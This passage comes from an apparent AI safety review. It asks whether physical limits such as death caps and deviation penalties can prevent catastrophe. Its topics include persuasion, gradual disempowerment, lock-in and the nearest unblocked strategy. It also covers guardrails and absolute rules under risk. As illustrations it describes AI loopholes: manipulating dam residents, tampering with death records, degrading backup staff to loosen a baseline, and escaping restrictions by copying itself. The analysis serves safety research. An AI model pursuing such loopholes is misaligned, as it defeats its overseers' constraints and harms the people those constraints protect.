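| Nobody ever turned the AI on | 14,000 | 4,100 |
| The AI hands over to trained staff with a tested plan | 11,000 | 1,100 |

If a constraint limits total deaths relative to a baseline without the AI, the AI is allowed to cause more deaths as it saves more lives. Adding up the increases in each person's risk doesn't solve this. If a patient would have died in the baseline, the AI could switch off their ventilator without increasing its score. Most people could be in this position if a society comes to rely on AI for its food, water and power.

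Lindner and colleagues therefore say that the baseline should be a known safe policy, perhaps one designed by experts. They consider this an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. Their explicit argument about values concerns the measure of deviation, which is the other part of the penalty. If an AI that runs a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, it will release a small amount of poison rather than a large amount of oxygen, unless someone specifies which is worse. Choosing a baseline also requires a value judgment, because calling a policy safe means deciding which risks patients or passengers should have to accept.

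Beckers and colleagues show how much can depend on who makes that decision. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it has programmed only two options, doing nothing or steering into the safety fence. The car hits the fence and injures its driver, Bob. This was better than doing nothing, but Bob says that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. Including that third option makes the manufacturer's choice look much worse, and whether to include it can't be settled by adding physical detail.

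Of the three meanings in the table, the handover to trained staff is probably the best for a system that people depend on. It is the strictest, and people can observe it. A hospital can hand one ward to its human staff for a day each month and measure how they do, whereas nobody can observe a world without the AI.

Such drills cost money, and staff who rarely treat patients lose their skills. The AI would gain from this loss of skill, because a weaker backup raises the number of deaths in the baseline and so loosens the limit. Designers could remove that incentive by fixing the baseline at the standard the staff reached in the first drills. Medicine will improve after that, so somebody will have to decide how much of the improvement patients are entitled to.

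## Catastrophes that cross no physical limit

Even with a perfect baseline, a limit on deaths or physical damage does not prevent a catastrophe that causes neither. For example, an AI might cause people to lose their ability to reason just by talking to them. People might also gradually lose their influence over the world, or bad institutions might become permanent.

The objection is that no simple physical limit separates these catastrophes from ordinary life, even though all of them have a physical side. A deluded person's brain, for example, differs from a clear-headed one in the strengths of some of its roughly $10^{14}$ connections. But the two brains weigh the same and use the same 20 watts, and nobody can turn the difference into a short rule like "below 80 decibels".

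### Persuasion that leaves people alive

Responding to *A list of core AI safety problems*, Wei Dai gave the example of AI-powered "memetic warfare" (ideas used as weapons) that makes all humans effectively insane. He suspected that specifying this catastrophe would take either a full account of human values or a solution to metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. To reject a manipulative argument, a checker has to determine that its conclusion is wrong. If the argument is about how people should live, the checker needs a specification of people's real values or of sound reasoning, and nobody can yet write down either.

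davidad replied that his design avoids the accidental version of this catastrophe, because it accepts only one kind of argument from a superintelligence. The system submits a policy, in the form of a much smaller neural network, and argues that the policy meets the specification in the world model. That argument contains nothing about what is good. People settle those questions earlier, while they draft the specification, with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than a human.

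Davidad conceded that deliberate misuse remains possible, since someone could add a detailed model of how people respond to language. The superintelligence's argument would still be purely descriptive, but the resulting policy would probably produce moral arguments once in use. To protect against this, he relies on limits on computing power and monitoring to enforce them. When another commenter compared AI to a hammer and suggested that misuse is a separate problem from alignment, Davidad disagreed. He wrote that catastrophic misuse becomes possible at a lower level of technology than catastrophic accidents, so people have to solve it sooner.

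For a policy that nobody has tampered with, davidad relied on the penalty for diverging from the status quo, combined with Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour. Dai asked how that could forbid propaganda and still permit useful work. Another participant answered that the AI might not need to persuade anyone, since the plan already requires worldwide agreement to follow its proposals. The participant also said that a short deadline makes the AI less likely to try to influence people's values, though some influence would happen anyway. The agreement and the deadline may make propaganda less likely, but the reply doesn't answer Dai's question about how to define it.

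Davidad's reply works for the design stage, because nobody has to evaluate a superintelligence's moral arguments if only a policy and a proof leave the box. The reply doesn't cover what the policy does afterwards. Kolly and Segerie describe low-level policies that might talk to patients, and they give "a very persuasive chatbot" as one example of a decisive intervention that stakeholders could choose. A specification for these systems has to separate acceptable from unacceptable persuasion, which was Dai's question.

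Boundaries don't separate them either, because speech reaches a person through the ears, a channel that any workable boundary permits. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggests that protecting the important boundaries achieves much, but not all, of what people mean by AI safety. Persuasion seems to belong to the part it doesn't achieve. In a January 2024 reply about particular boundary violations, linked in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad suggested an extra rule under which sandboxed AIs of roughly human ability would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could read as a meaningful message.

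However, Dai may have overstated how much a checker needs to know. Suppose an AI argues for a claim to one group of people and against it to a similar group, and 95% of each group ends up agreeing with the AI. Evidence can hardly have persuaded both groups, and a checker can tell this without knowing whether the claim is true. This test doesn't detect persuasion that works in only one direction. It also requires either experiments on real people or a detailed model of them, and davidad wanted to keep such models away from the planner.

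### The gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future without any manipulation or disobedient AI. (Nora Ammann of the Safeguarded AI programme is a co-author.) Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't function without people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour. States need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so even autocrats have to keep some popular support.

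Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People's losses of economic and political influence also reinforce each other. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but firms that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

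In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may still get richer. If an economy grows by 10% a year for 30 years while people's share of its income falls from 60% to 6%, it ends up about 17 times as large and people's income rises by about 74%. Such an economy could satisfy Davidad's resource floor, which guarantees everyone at least their previous standard of living, the whole time, even as people go from commanding most of its income to commanding very little.

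In absolute disempowerment, people lose physical resources they need, either because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive. A resource floor would detect this, but probably only after people had lost the power to do anything about it. A constraint with a 50-year horizon could in principle forbid the first steps, if its world model could forecast economics and politics that far ahead. It would also need to cover the whole group of AIs, since removing any one of them would barely change the outcome.

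Some signs of disempowerment are measurable but not physical. For example, a government could require that at least half of all income goes to human labour. That requirement needs no theory of the good life, but companies could easily satisfy it by paying people generously for pretend jobs, which would protect their income without giving them any leverage.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers the scenario unlikely to unfold as described. He objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Their expectations alone can change events, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank. Major conflict over AI might begin well before AI is powerful enough to displace anyone.

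This is a fair criticism of the forecast, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that competition will defeat it. But the criticism does little to support the case for physical constraints. If people stop their own disempowerment, they will do it through politics, and a limit on deaths will play no part unless the conflict becomes violent enough to reach that limit.

### Institutions that nobody can replace

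Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most abhorrent systems in history relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government with AI soldiers, police and workers would not rely on people in this way. It could indefinitely keep everyone fed, housed and healthy, perhaps even lowering the death rate, while allowing them no say in anything.

In any given week, a permanent dictatorship can look the same as one that will fall in ten years. They differ in what people can still do, so a constraint on that week's events can't distinguish them. Relative reachability, the penalty for making states of the world harder to reach, comes closer because it measures lost options, but those options are the AI's. A version for lock-in would have to measure whether people could still replace their government, and someone would have to choose which of people's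 many options must be preserved.

In his 2022 post, davidad treated lock-in as a harm to limit rather than eliminate. The founders would set the length of the top-level policy's term, perhaps decades, by weighing the harm of certain kinds of lock-in during that period against the time needed to solve a more ambitious version of alignment. This is reasonable if the lock-in ends with the term, but habits and institutions that form over decades don't disappear when a system shuts down.

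### Catastrophe as lost value

Philosophers define existential catastrophe broadly enough to include all of these cases. Nick Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. His 2013 examples include permanent stagnation and an advanced civilisation with flaws that nobody can correct. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes inescapable dystopias, even ones that most of their inhabitants want. One example might be a society whose members an AI has persuaded to love their situation.

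In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition in terms of expected value. If $V$ is the value of the future, an event is an existential catastrophe when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{after the event}]}{\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{before the event}]}$$

is far below 1. They had in mind a totalitarian world government that people have only a slim chance of escaping. It is unclear whether humanity's potential is permanently lost in that case, since people might still recover it. But if the chance of escape is 5% and the future is worth nothing otherwise, at least 95% of the expected value disappears on the day the government takes power, whether or not anybody dies.

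None of these definitions refers to a physical event. Even extinction counts because of the value it destroys. Value might also depend on things outside human bodies. For example, an AI could secretly create and torment minds that people would care about without harming any human. So nobody can define existential catastrophe exactly in physical terms without deciding what is valuable. A conservative physical constraint might still prevent it, because the constraint has to exclude every catastrophe but doesn't have to describe what they have in common.

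Marklund and colleagues measure lost value as a degree of catastrophe. It is 0 if the AI leaves people as well off as they would be with no agent, and 1 if the future is worth only as much to them as a trajectory unrelated to their preferences.

Theorists more often compare an AI's outcome with the best or worst possible one. Marklund and colleagues reject the best outcome as a reference because an AI can fall short of it and still do a lot of good. The worst outcome would come from a malicious AI, while the usual worry is an AI that causes a disaster as a by-product of pursuing the wrong goal. Their example is a designer in the computer game Minecraft who wants a beautiful city and has a phobia of spiders. Setting every block in the world at random would leave no city, which is a catastrophe for the designer. It would still be far better than a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders,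 which random blocks would almost never form.

Another of their examples is a 48-by-48 grid in which one location is best, another is worst and people slowly move the world towards the best one. With no agent, the future is worth about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the world being as good as it already is, and 3.7 from the progress that people will make. The unrelated trajectory is worth 0. The same numbers can describe lock-in. An AI that freezes the world in its present state achieves 4.1, so its degree of catastrophe is

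$$\frac{7.8 - 4.1}{7.8 - 0} \approx 0.47$$

That is almost half of a full catastrophe, even though nothing in the world has moved. An impact measure that uses the starting state as its baseline would give this AI a perfect score.

This calculation is possible for the grid because Marklund and colleagues specified how the best and worst locations are distributed. In general, every value in the definition is an expectation under the designer's true reward function. They assume that designers could write this function down given enough time, and they represent the designers' initial uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Nobody has such a distribution for the real world. Without one, we can't calculate either reference value or the AI's own performance, so the definition clarifies what a constraint should prevent but can't serve as the constraint.

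### Whether an incomplete specification must fail

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, goes further and offers a proof that nobody can ever specify harm completely. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and $I$ the information in a specification. The entropy $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about what is harmful, measured in bits, and the mutual information $I(O;I)$ is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

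$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

whenever harm is "external" to the specification.

For any two quantities, information theory guarantees only $\le$. The reason is the identity

$$I(O;I) = H(O) - H(O \mid I)$$

where $H(O \mid I)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the specification. The inequality is strict exactly when some uncertainty remains. Young gets the strict version by assuming that an external $O$ contains information that is not in $I$, which is the same claim in other words. Being external in the ordinary sense isn't enough. A coin that lands in another room is external to an accurate note about how it landed, yet the note removes all the uncertainty. Where Young describes how to test the theorem, the inequality appears as $\le$. The theorem therefore establishes that a specification that leaves something out is incomplete, but not that every specification must leave something out.

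It's still plausible that any real specification of harm will be incomplete, since people disagree about what the word means. For a conservative constraint, however, incompleteness isn't necessarily a problem. Suppose 1% of an AI's possible plans are harmful, and compare two rules:

| Rule | Share of $H(O)$ captured | Harmful plans that it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids half of all plans, including every harmful one | 12% | None |
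| Forbids 99% of the harmful plans and no others | 98% | 1 in 100 |

Young calls the share in the middle column the safety-capability ratio and treats a system with a higher ratio as better aligned. By that standard, the rule that permits some harmful plans is much better, but only the other rule is safe, because it excludes every harmful plan despite its low ratio.

Young's conclusions are compatible with this. Young recommends systems that can operate safely despite incomplete specifications, and suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. The hard part is showing that a rule excludes every harmful plan. Engineers can do this for deaths from collisions with a robot arm, but for persuasion or lock-in they would first have to know which plans are harmful.

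### The nearest plan that the rule permits

A rule that permits 1 harmful plan in 100 might be tolerable if plans arrived at random. But a capable planner searches for the plans that score best, and these may well be among the harmful ones the rule permits. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Deaths may be a good proxy for catastrophe across all the disasters in history, but they become a worse one when an AI is looking for effective plans that kill nobody.

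When a rule forbids the most effective plan, the next best is often a close variant that the rule doesn't cover. Yudkowsky called this the nearest unblocked strategy. Imagine an AI whose task is to build a dam in a valley where the residents will refuse permission. The scores are invented:

| Plan | Task score | Physical rule that would forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the residents | 1.00 | A cap on deaths |
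| Sedate them until the dam is finished | 0.98 | A limit on drugs entering people's bodies |
| Lock them in their homes | 0.95 | A limit on confinement |
| Manipulate them into wanting the dam | 0.93 | None |
| Ask them, and accept a refusal | 0.40 | None needed |

Each new rule moves the AI down one row, and after three rules it resorts to manipulation. The residents are alive, awake and free to leave, and they have agreed to the dam, so the plan would satisfy even a rule requiring consent. Adding physical rules can therefore push a planner towards harms that can't be described in physical terms.

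Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a related effect in a 2020 model. In it, an AI divides limited resources among everything people care about, but its goal includes only some of those things. Under fairly general conditions, the AI eventually takes resources away from everything the goal leaves out. If the rules protect people's health, food and housing but not their independent judgement, a strong enough optimiser will sacrifice that judgement when it gets in the way of the task.

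In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson state the most extreme version, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law: virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They examine the argument that any specification of values will be imperfect, that an imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to dismantle its surroundings for resources, and that people can't survive this. According to this argument, restrictions won't help, because a powerful enough agent can act through people and organisations, build copies of itself, dismantle whatever restricts it or do something nobody foresaw.

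The guaranteed-safety approach has partial answers. A check on the policy before deployment is harder to dismantle than a restriction on an AI that is already deployed. Bounded scores and davidad's 98% cap are meant to keep the AI from pursuing anything to the extreme. But finding a policy and a proof that it satisfies the specification requires a very powerful search. A commenter on the 2022 post warned that whatever can find such a policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

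It may be impossible to settle the matter with a formal model. Kovarik and colleagues list conditions that a model must meet to be informative about this argument. Among other things, "human" and "happy" can't be ready-made variables, the agent must be able to take apart virtually anything, and some of the possible outcomes must represent human extinction. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fails the first condition.) The model must also allow at least one way around restrictions, such as acting through other agents or making copies. A rigorous proof also requires a model that experts can solve. Each condition makes the model more complicated, so perhaps no solvable model will meet them all. Anyone who wants to prove that a set of physical constraints would withstand extreme optimisation faces the same difficulty.

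### Deadlines, narrow channels and overlapping constraints

Davidad didn't expect constraints to protect people forever. According to Kolly and Segerie, he hoped to find a set that ensures safety for a few weeks, until a better solution arrives. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, given how much influence the system would have. A deadline of a few weeks is a good defence against an AI that plans to entrench itself, because nothing after the deadline affects its reward. It works less well against slow drift. If each weekly term reduces the share of important decisions that people make by half a percent, no single week looks alarming, but after ten years of renewals

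$$0.995^{520} \approx 7\%$$

of the original share is left. Operators could compare each week with the first one instead of the week before. They would then have to decide which of the changes since then people had freely chosen.

Narrow output channels help especially against persuasion. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes to limit and penalise the complexity of the plans that leave the box, so that a superintelligence can't hide a copy of itself in one. But a persuasive text is much smaller than a superintelligence. A policy network with a million 16-bit parameters contains 16 million bits, enough for about 1,000 pages of plain text. A complexity limit low enough to exclude a pamphlet would therefore exclude most useful policies too, so preventing persuasion would depend on the rule against meaningful messages. Neither measure would prevent gradual disempowerment, since an AI that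 never communicates with anyone can still replace the people whose work it does.

Davidad would also apply many constraints at once. His property Q is a conjunction of many others, and Kolly and Segerie list further limits on the space an agent works in, its role, its complexity, its influence (several policies have to agree before anything happens) and its ambition. If a dangerous plan has a 10% chance of passing each of six constraints and these chances are independent, it passes all six with probability

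$$0.1^6 = \text{one in a million}$$

But the chances aren't independent if all six constraints have the same gap. If 5% of dangerous plans work purely through persuasion and none of the constraints covers persuasion, the probability that a dangerous plan gets past all six is about 5%, and adding more constraints of the same kind won't reduce it.

The automated red team that davidad wants, which searches for permitted outcomes that people would hate, might find such shared gaps. It has an advantage against persuasion, because the people who judge a simulated future haven't lived through it and still have their present values. But his world model is deliberately vague about human behaviour. It allows people to react to almost any policy with mass delusion or with none, so the red team can't use it to find which policies would cause mass delusion. Designers could give the red team a separate,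 detailed model of how people respond to language, but that is the component davidad feared someone would misuse.

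## Useful actions the limits would forbid

Tightening the limits to close gaps would also forbid more of what people want from a powerful AI. Davidad's boundaries, for example, would let an AI protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. A tumour grows inside the body, so an AI that removed one without being asked would itself cross the person's boundary.

About ten million people die of cancer every year. The rule would do less harm than one might expect from that number, because doctors can still treat patients who consent, and an AI could still design a drug that people then test and prescribe. But the rule makes a distinction that is odd from a patient's point of view. Human papillomavirus causes nearly all cervical cancer, so the AI could keep the virus from reaching a woman but couldn't treat the resulting tumour on its own initiative.

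### Vaccines and power stations

Suppose an AI plans to vaccinate 5 billion people against a disease that would otherwise kill 2 million of them. The vaccine prevents the disease completely but kills one person in a million. For a billion of the people, who are young, the disease is even less dangerous than the vaccine and kills only one in two million. With these invented figures, a limit of 100 deaths gives different verdicts depending on how the designers count:

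| What the limit counts | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected total deaths | −1,995,000 | Permitted |
| People who die but would have lived | About 5,000 | Forbidden |
| Sum of increases in individual risk | 500, all among the young | Forbidden |

Adding up the increases in individual risk seemed the best of these methods for a worldwide limit, because it doesn't let an AI kill one person to save another. But here it also blocks a campaign that saves almost 2 million lives.

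Caps on physical change in general would forbid even more. Solar farms produce about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so supplying all the world's electricity this way would take roughly 350,000 square kilometres, about the area of Germany. A cap loose enough to permit this would also permit an AI to pave over Germany, and a stricter cap would forbid both. With some baselines for measuring change, the AI would also have a reason to undo the benefits of whatever it did build, which is called offsetting.

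### Choosing the permitted risk

The permitted probability of causing a death can't be zero, or the AI could do almost nothing, so someone has to choose the number.

Societies already accept some risk of death from useful technology. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, calculate that the United States tolerates about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 road vehicles. At that rate, a million household robots would kill about 130 people a year, which would exceed a limit of 100. However, Bajgar and Horenovsky think advanced AI may be orders of magnitude safer in some uses.

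Acceptable risk also changes with knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. A regulator who had demanded the modern rate in 1870 might have stopped most bridge building and the experience that helped engineers improve. People can't learn from human extinction, which is a good reason to set a much stricter limit for it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a societal risk curve, which can make that distinction by setting a permitted yearly frequency for each size of accident.

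### Model error over many steps

The permitted risk also determines how long an AI can work, because its world model may be wrong. As before, a guarantee holds over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the highest chance of a model error per step. For 10,000 steps and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, this is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.990$$

Raising it to 0.999 requires an $\epsilon$ of about one in ten million. In general, a target $g$ close to 1 requires an error rate per step of at most about $(1-g)/n$:

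| Guarantee wanted | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | One step a second for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 99.9% | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 99.9999% | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |

At one step a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the error rate $\epsilon$ is below $10^{-7}$, engineers would need about 30 million independent steps without an error, which would take nearly a year at the same speed. For $10^{-10}$, they would need about 950 years.

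The bound is pessimistic because many model errors do no harm. An AI that wrongly predicts tomorrow's rainfall may still have a safe plan. But a verifier can allow for this only if it can prove which errors are harmless.

Designers could also reduce $\epsilon$ by making the model vaguer, for instance by allowing each person a wider range of behaviour. A vaguer model is less likely to be wrong, but it includes more ways for a plan to end badly, so fewer plans pass the check. A strong guarantee is therefore much easier to get for a short, simple task than for a project like replacing a country's power stations.

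### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty with absolute moral rules, such as a rule never to kill an innocent person. Standard decision theory recommends maximising expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, this approach may be hard to reconcile with absolute constraints and may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous disasters.

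In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) discuss a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Nobody knows whether the skier intends this, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier. One possible rule permits shooting if the probability that the skier is guilty is at least, say, 95%. Suppose there are two such skiers on separate slopes, and each has an independent 96% probability of being guilty. The rule permits each shot on its own but forbids the two together, because the probability that both skiers are guilty is only about 92%.

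Criminal courts have a similar problem. They could never convict anyone if they required certainty, but if they convict whenever they are 99% certain, a thousand convictions will almost surely include at least one innocent person. An AI that makes thousands of decisions a day would almost surely make a mistake much sooner.

One way to make absolute rules usable is to ignore any sufficiently small chance of breaking them, a strategy that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls discounting. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, objects that discounting treats a tiny risk of killing one person and the same risk of killing a billion people as equally unimportant. The alternative proposed there is to round expectations instead of probabilities. Let $D(a)$ be the weight of the duties that act $a$ breaks, with each killing counting as 1. The AI calculates

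$$D_n(a) = n \times \text{round}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[D(a)]}{n}\right)$$

and chooses the act with the lowest result, using ordinary expected value to break ties. The number $n$ depends on the context.

If $n$ is 0.05, any number of expected deaths below 0.025 rounds to zero. A 1% risk of killing one person then counts as zero, while a 1% risk of killing a thousand people counts as 10. A risk of killing everyone alive would round to zero only if it were below about 3 in a trillion. Nobody could show that a large project meets that standard, so designers would have to raise $n$ for such projects, and their choice of $n$ would largely determine which ones are allowed.

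Rounding also lets an AI split a risk into small parts. If a hundred acts each have a 1% chance of killing someone, each risk rounds to zero, though together the acts cause one expected death. Barrington suggests making $n$ smaller as the risk adds up. A limit on a whole trajectory avoids the problem within the period it covers, but not when operators renew it repeatedly. If they permit a one-in-a-million risk each week, the total reaches about 1 in 1,900 after ten years.

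In another of Barrington's examples, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills Amber but prevents many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her. The 1% risk to Amber rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger for the sake of the others. But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, the rule against killing would forbid it, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten her. He should therefore pull the trigger only while he doesn't know. Barrington finds this plausible for someone with absolute duties, but an AI that reasons this way has an incentive to avoid finding out whether its actions would kill someone.

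Barrington's main argument for absolute rules suggests that they rarely prevent anything good when the forbidden act is extreme. If an AI tries to kill millions of people, either people would really want this or the AI is misaligned. Suppose the prior probability is one in a billion for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Then the chance that people would really want it is about one in a million, and a ban would almost never prevent anything good. (It would also stop an AI from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently, even if the AI were right about their wellbeing.) The argument is much weaker for large but ordinary projects. An AI that tries to vaccinate billions of people or rebuild the power grid may well be doing what people want, so a ban would often prevent something good.

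### Negative rights as constraints

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that every civilian AI system pursue its own task within limits set by negative rights rather than by the size of its effects. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference, whereas positive rights entitle them to something, such as health care. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that countries could agree on a basic set of negative rights, since practically all countries already protect life, physical integrity and property to some extent. An AI would have no duty to cure cancer but could treat patients who want treatment. It could also build solar farms of any size on land whose owners had agreed to sell.

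A behaviour respects these negative rights if a particular system of courts would judge that it does, and the AI has to predict that judgement. Courts can balance most rights against each other or against the public interest. For example, they may weigh one person's freedom of speech against another's privacy, but they can't balance the right not to be tortured against anything. Because of this flexibility, negative rights would forbid fewer useful actions than a fixed physical cap. However, judges would make many of the value judgements that a physical cap was meant to avoid.

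For uncertain cases, Bajgar and Horenovsky propose a risk threshold that is extremely low but not zero, "to avoid paralysis". The AI also loses points for smaller risks. If the most it can score on its task is $R_{\max}$, and it should never accept a probability above $q$ of violating a right, the penalty for a violation has to be

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{q}$$

(Their text uses the probability that the AI respects the right in place of $q$. This looks like a mistake, because with a target of 99.9% the penalty would barely exceed the reward.) If $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $q$ is one in a million, the penalty is a million points. A plan with half that risk then lowers the expected score by half a point, and the AI will choose it if the task is worth more than that. The method works only if the task score has an upper limit.

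Bajgar and Horenovsky also see a role for physical rules where they are enough to protect a right. A rule that keeps a robot two metres away from people would prevent it from crushing anyone, but would also prevent it from helping someone out of bed.

### A guardrail that doesn't know the truth

An AI that has to keep each risk below a threshold may not know which theory of the world is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested how much reward an agent loses by being cautious about this uncertainty. In their game, called an exploding bandit, the agent chooses one of 10 levers on each of up to 25 turns. It can see a list of ten zeros and ones for each lever, but another such list is hidden. A lever's average reward is the number of places where both its list and the hidden list have a one, and random noise raises or lowers each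 reward.

The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about the hidden list and learns from the rewards. If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The levers with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues designed the game this way to represent cases where profit conflicts with safety.

A guardrail blocks every lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a threshold $C$, and the game also ends if it blocks them all. Bengio and colleagues compared several ways of making the estimate, with 10,000 games for each setting:

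| Estimate of the risk | Explosions and reward |
|---|---|
| The true risk, which a real system wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at low $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Average over all theories, weighted by plausibility | No explosions at low $C$. At higher $C$, frequent explosions and usually less reward than with the true risk |
| Worst case over many theories ($\alpha$ near 0) | Few explosions, but little reward, because the guardrail blocked almost everything |
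| Worst case over a few theories ($\alpha$ near 1) | Frequent explosions, with more reward up to a point |
| The theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted risk | Much like the worst case over many theories |

The number $\alpha$ determines which theories the worst case includes. A theory is included if its plausibility is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined plausibility of itself and all theories ranked above it. Middling values of $\alpha$ gave results close to those of the weighted average.

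The many explosions at $C = 0.1$, even with the true risk, are a result of repetition. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%$$

To keep the risk for the whole game below 1%, $C$ would have to be about 0.0004.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst case never underestimates the true risk, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory. In this game the initial probability is 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The guardrail blocks almost everything when $\alpha$ is that close to zero. When $\alpha$ is large, it usually underestimates the danger of levers that have a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

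This test is very small, and its designers built the conflict between reward and safety into it. But the problem could be worse in reality, where an AI would have to consider far more than 1,024 theories and might need a much smaller $\alpha$. More data doesn't always help, because some theories can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict that a harmless action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

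A small $\alpha$ does have one advantage for a limit on deaths. Training data can't show whether an AI has learned to predict actual deaths or recorded ones, but a cautious guardrail keeps both theories in consideration. It can therefore block the first attempt at tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the true theory. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit developing an AI system that could serve as this kind of guardrail.

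### Limiting capability

An objective that scores only outcomes is attractive because it could reward an AI for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. This example comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, who prove that under certain conditions such an objective leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe. Let $r^*$ be what people actually want and $\hat r$ the objective they give the AI. Catastrophe means that the expected outcome is worse than a threshold $V^\dagger$. This threshold lies between what an AI would achieve by acting without any information, which is fairly harmless, and what it would achieve by expertly pursuing an unrelated goal. The AI can avoid catastrophe only if $\hat r$ contains enough information about $r^*$:

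$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; d\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the value people get when the AI pursues the best unrelated goal. The function $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. The probability that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, is $p$. The designers have to identify a safe outcome and roughly $1/p$ alternatives in case it turns out to be unattainable.

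The theorem has several conditions:

- The designers fix $\hat r$ in advance, and it scores only outcomes, not how the AI achieves them.
- The AI knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.
- What people want is statistically independent of which outcomes are attainable.
- The values of different outcomes are independent of each other and come from the same distribution.

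Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion. The objective then needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is far larger than any list of physical limits, but smaller than many language models. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In their example of a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes.

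The last condition, that the value of each outcome is independent of all the others, is hard to accept for physical limits. If it held, a world's close resemblance to today's would be no evidence that people could live in it. The case for limiting physical change depends on that resemblance being evidence.

A second theorem relaxes the condition by sorting outcomes into groups and giving every outcome in a group the same value. If one group contains all worlds much like today's, an AI can probably reach it by doing very little, so $p$ is close to 1 and the bound in the example drops to about 4 bits. The theorem then no longer rules out a short specification, though it doesn't prove that one is safe. Marklund and colleagues doubt that such grouping helps much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups but less so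 for one as broad as "much like today".

They also prove that a simple objective can be useful if the AI is limited enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In this version, the AI starts with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. It then chooses each policy $\pi$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\lambda \hat r(\pi)}$$

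where $\hat r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected score and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the AI concentrates on the policies with the highest scores.

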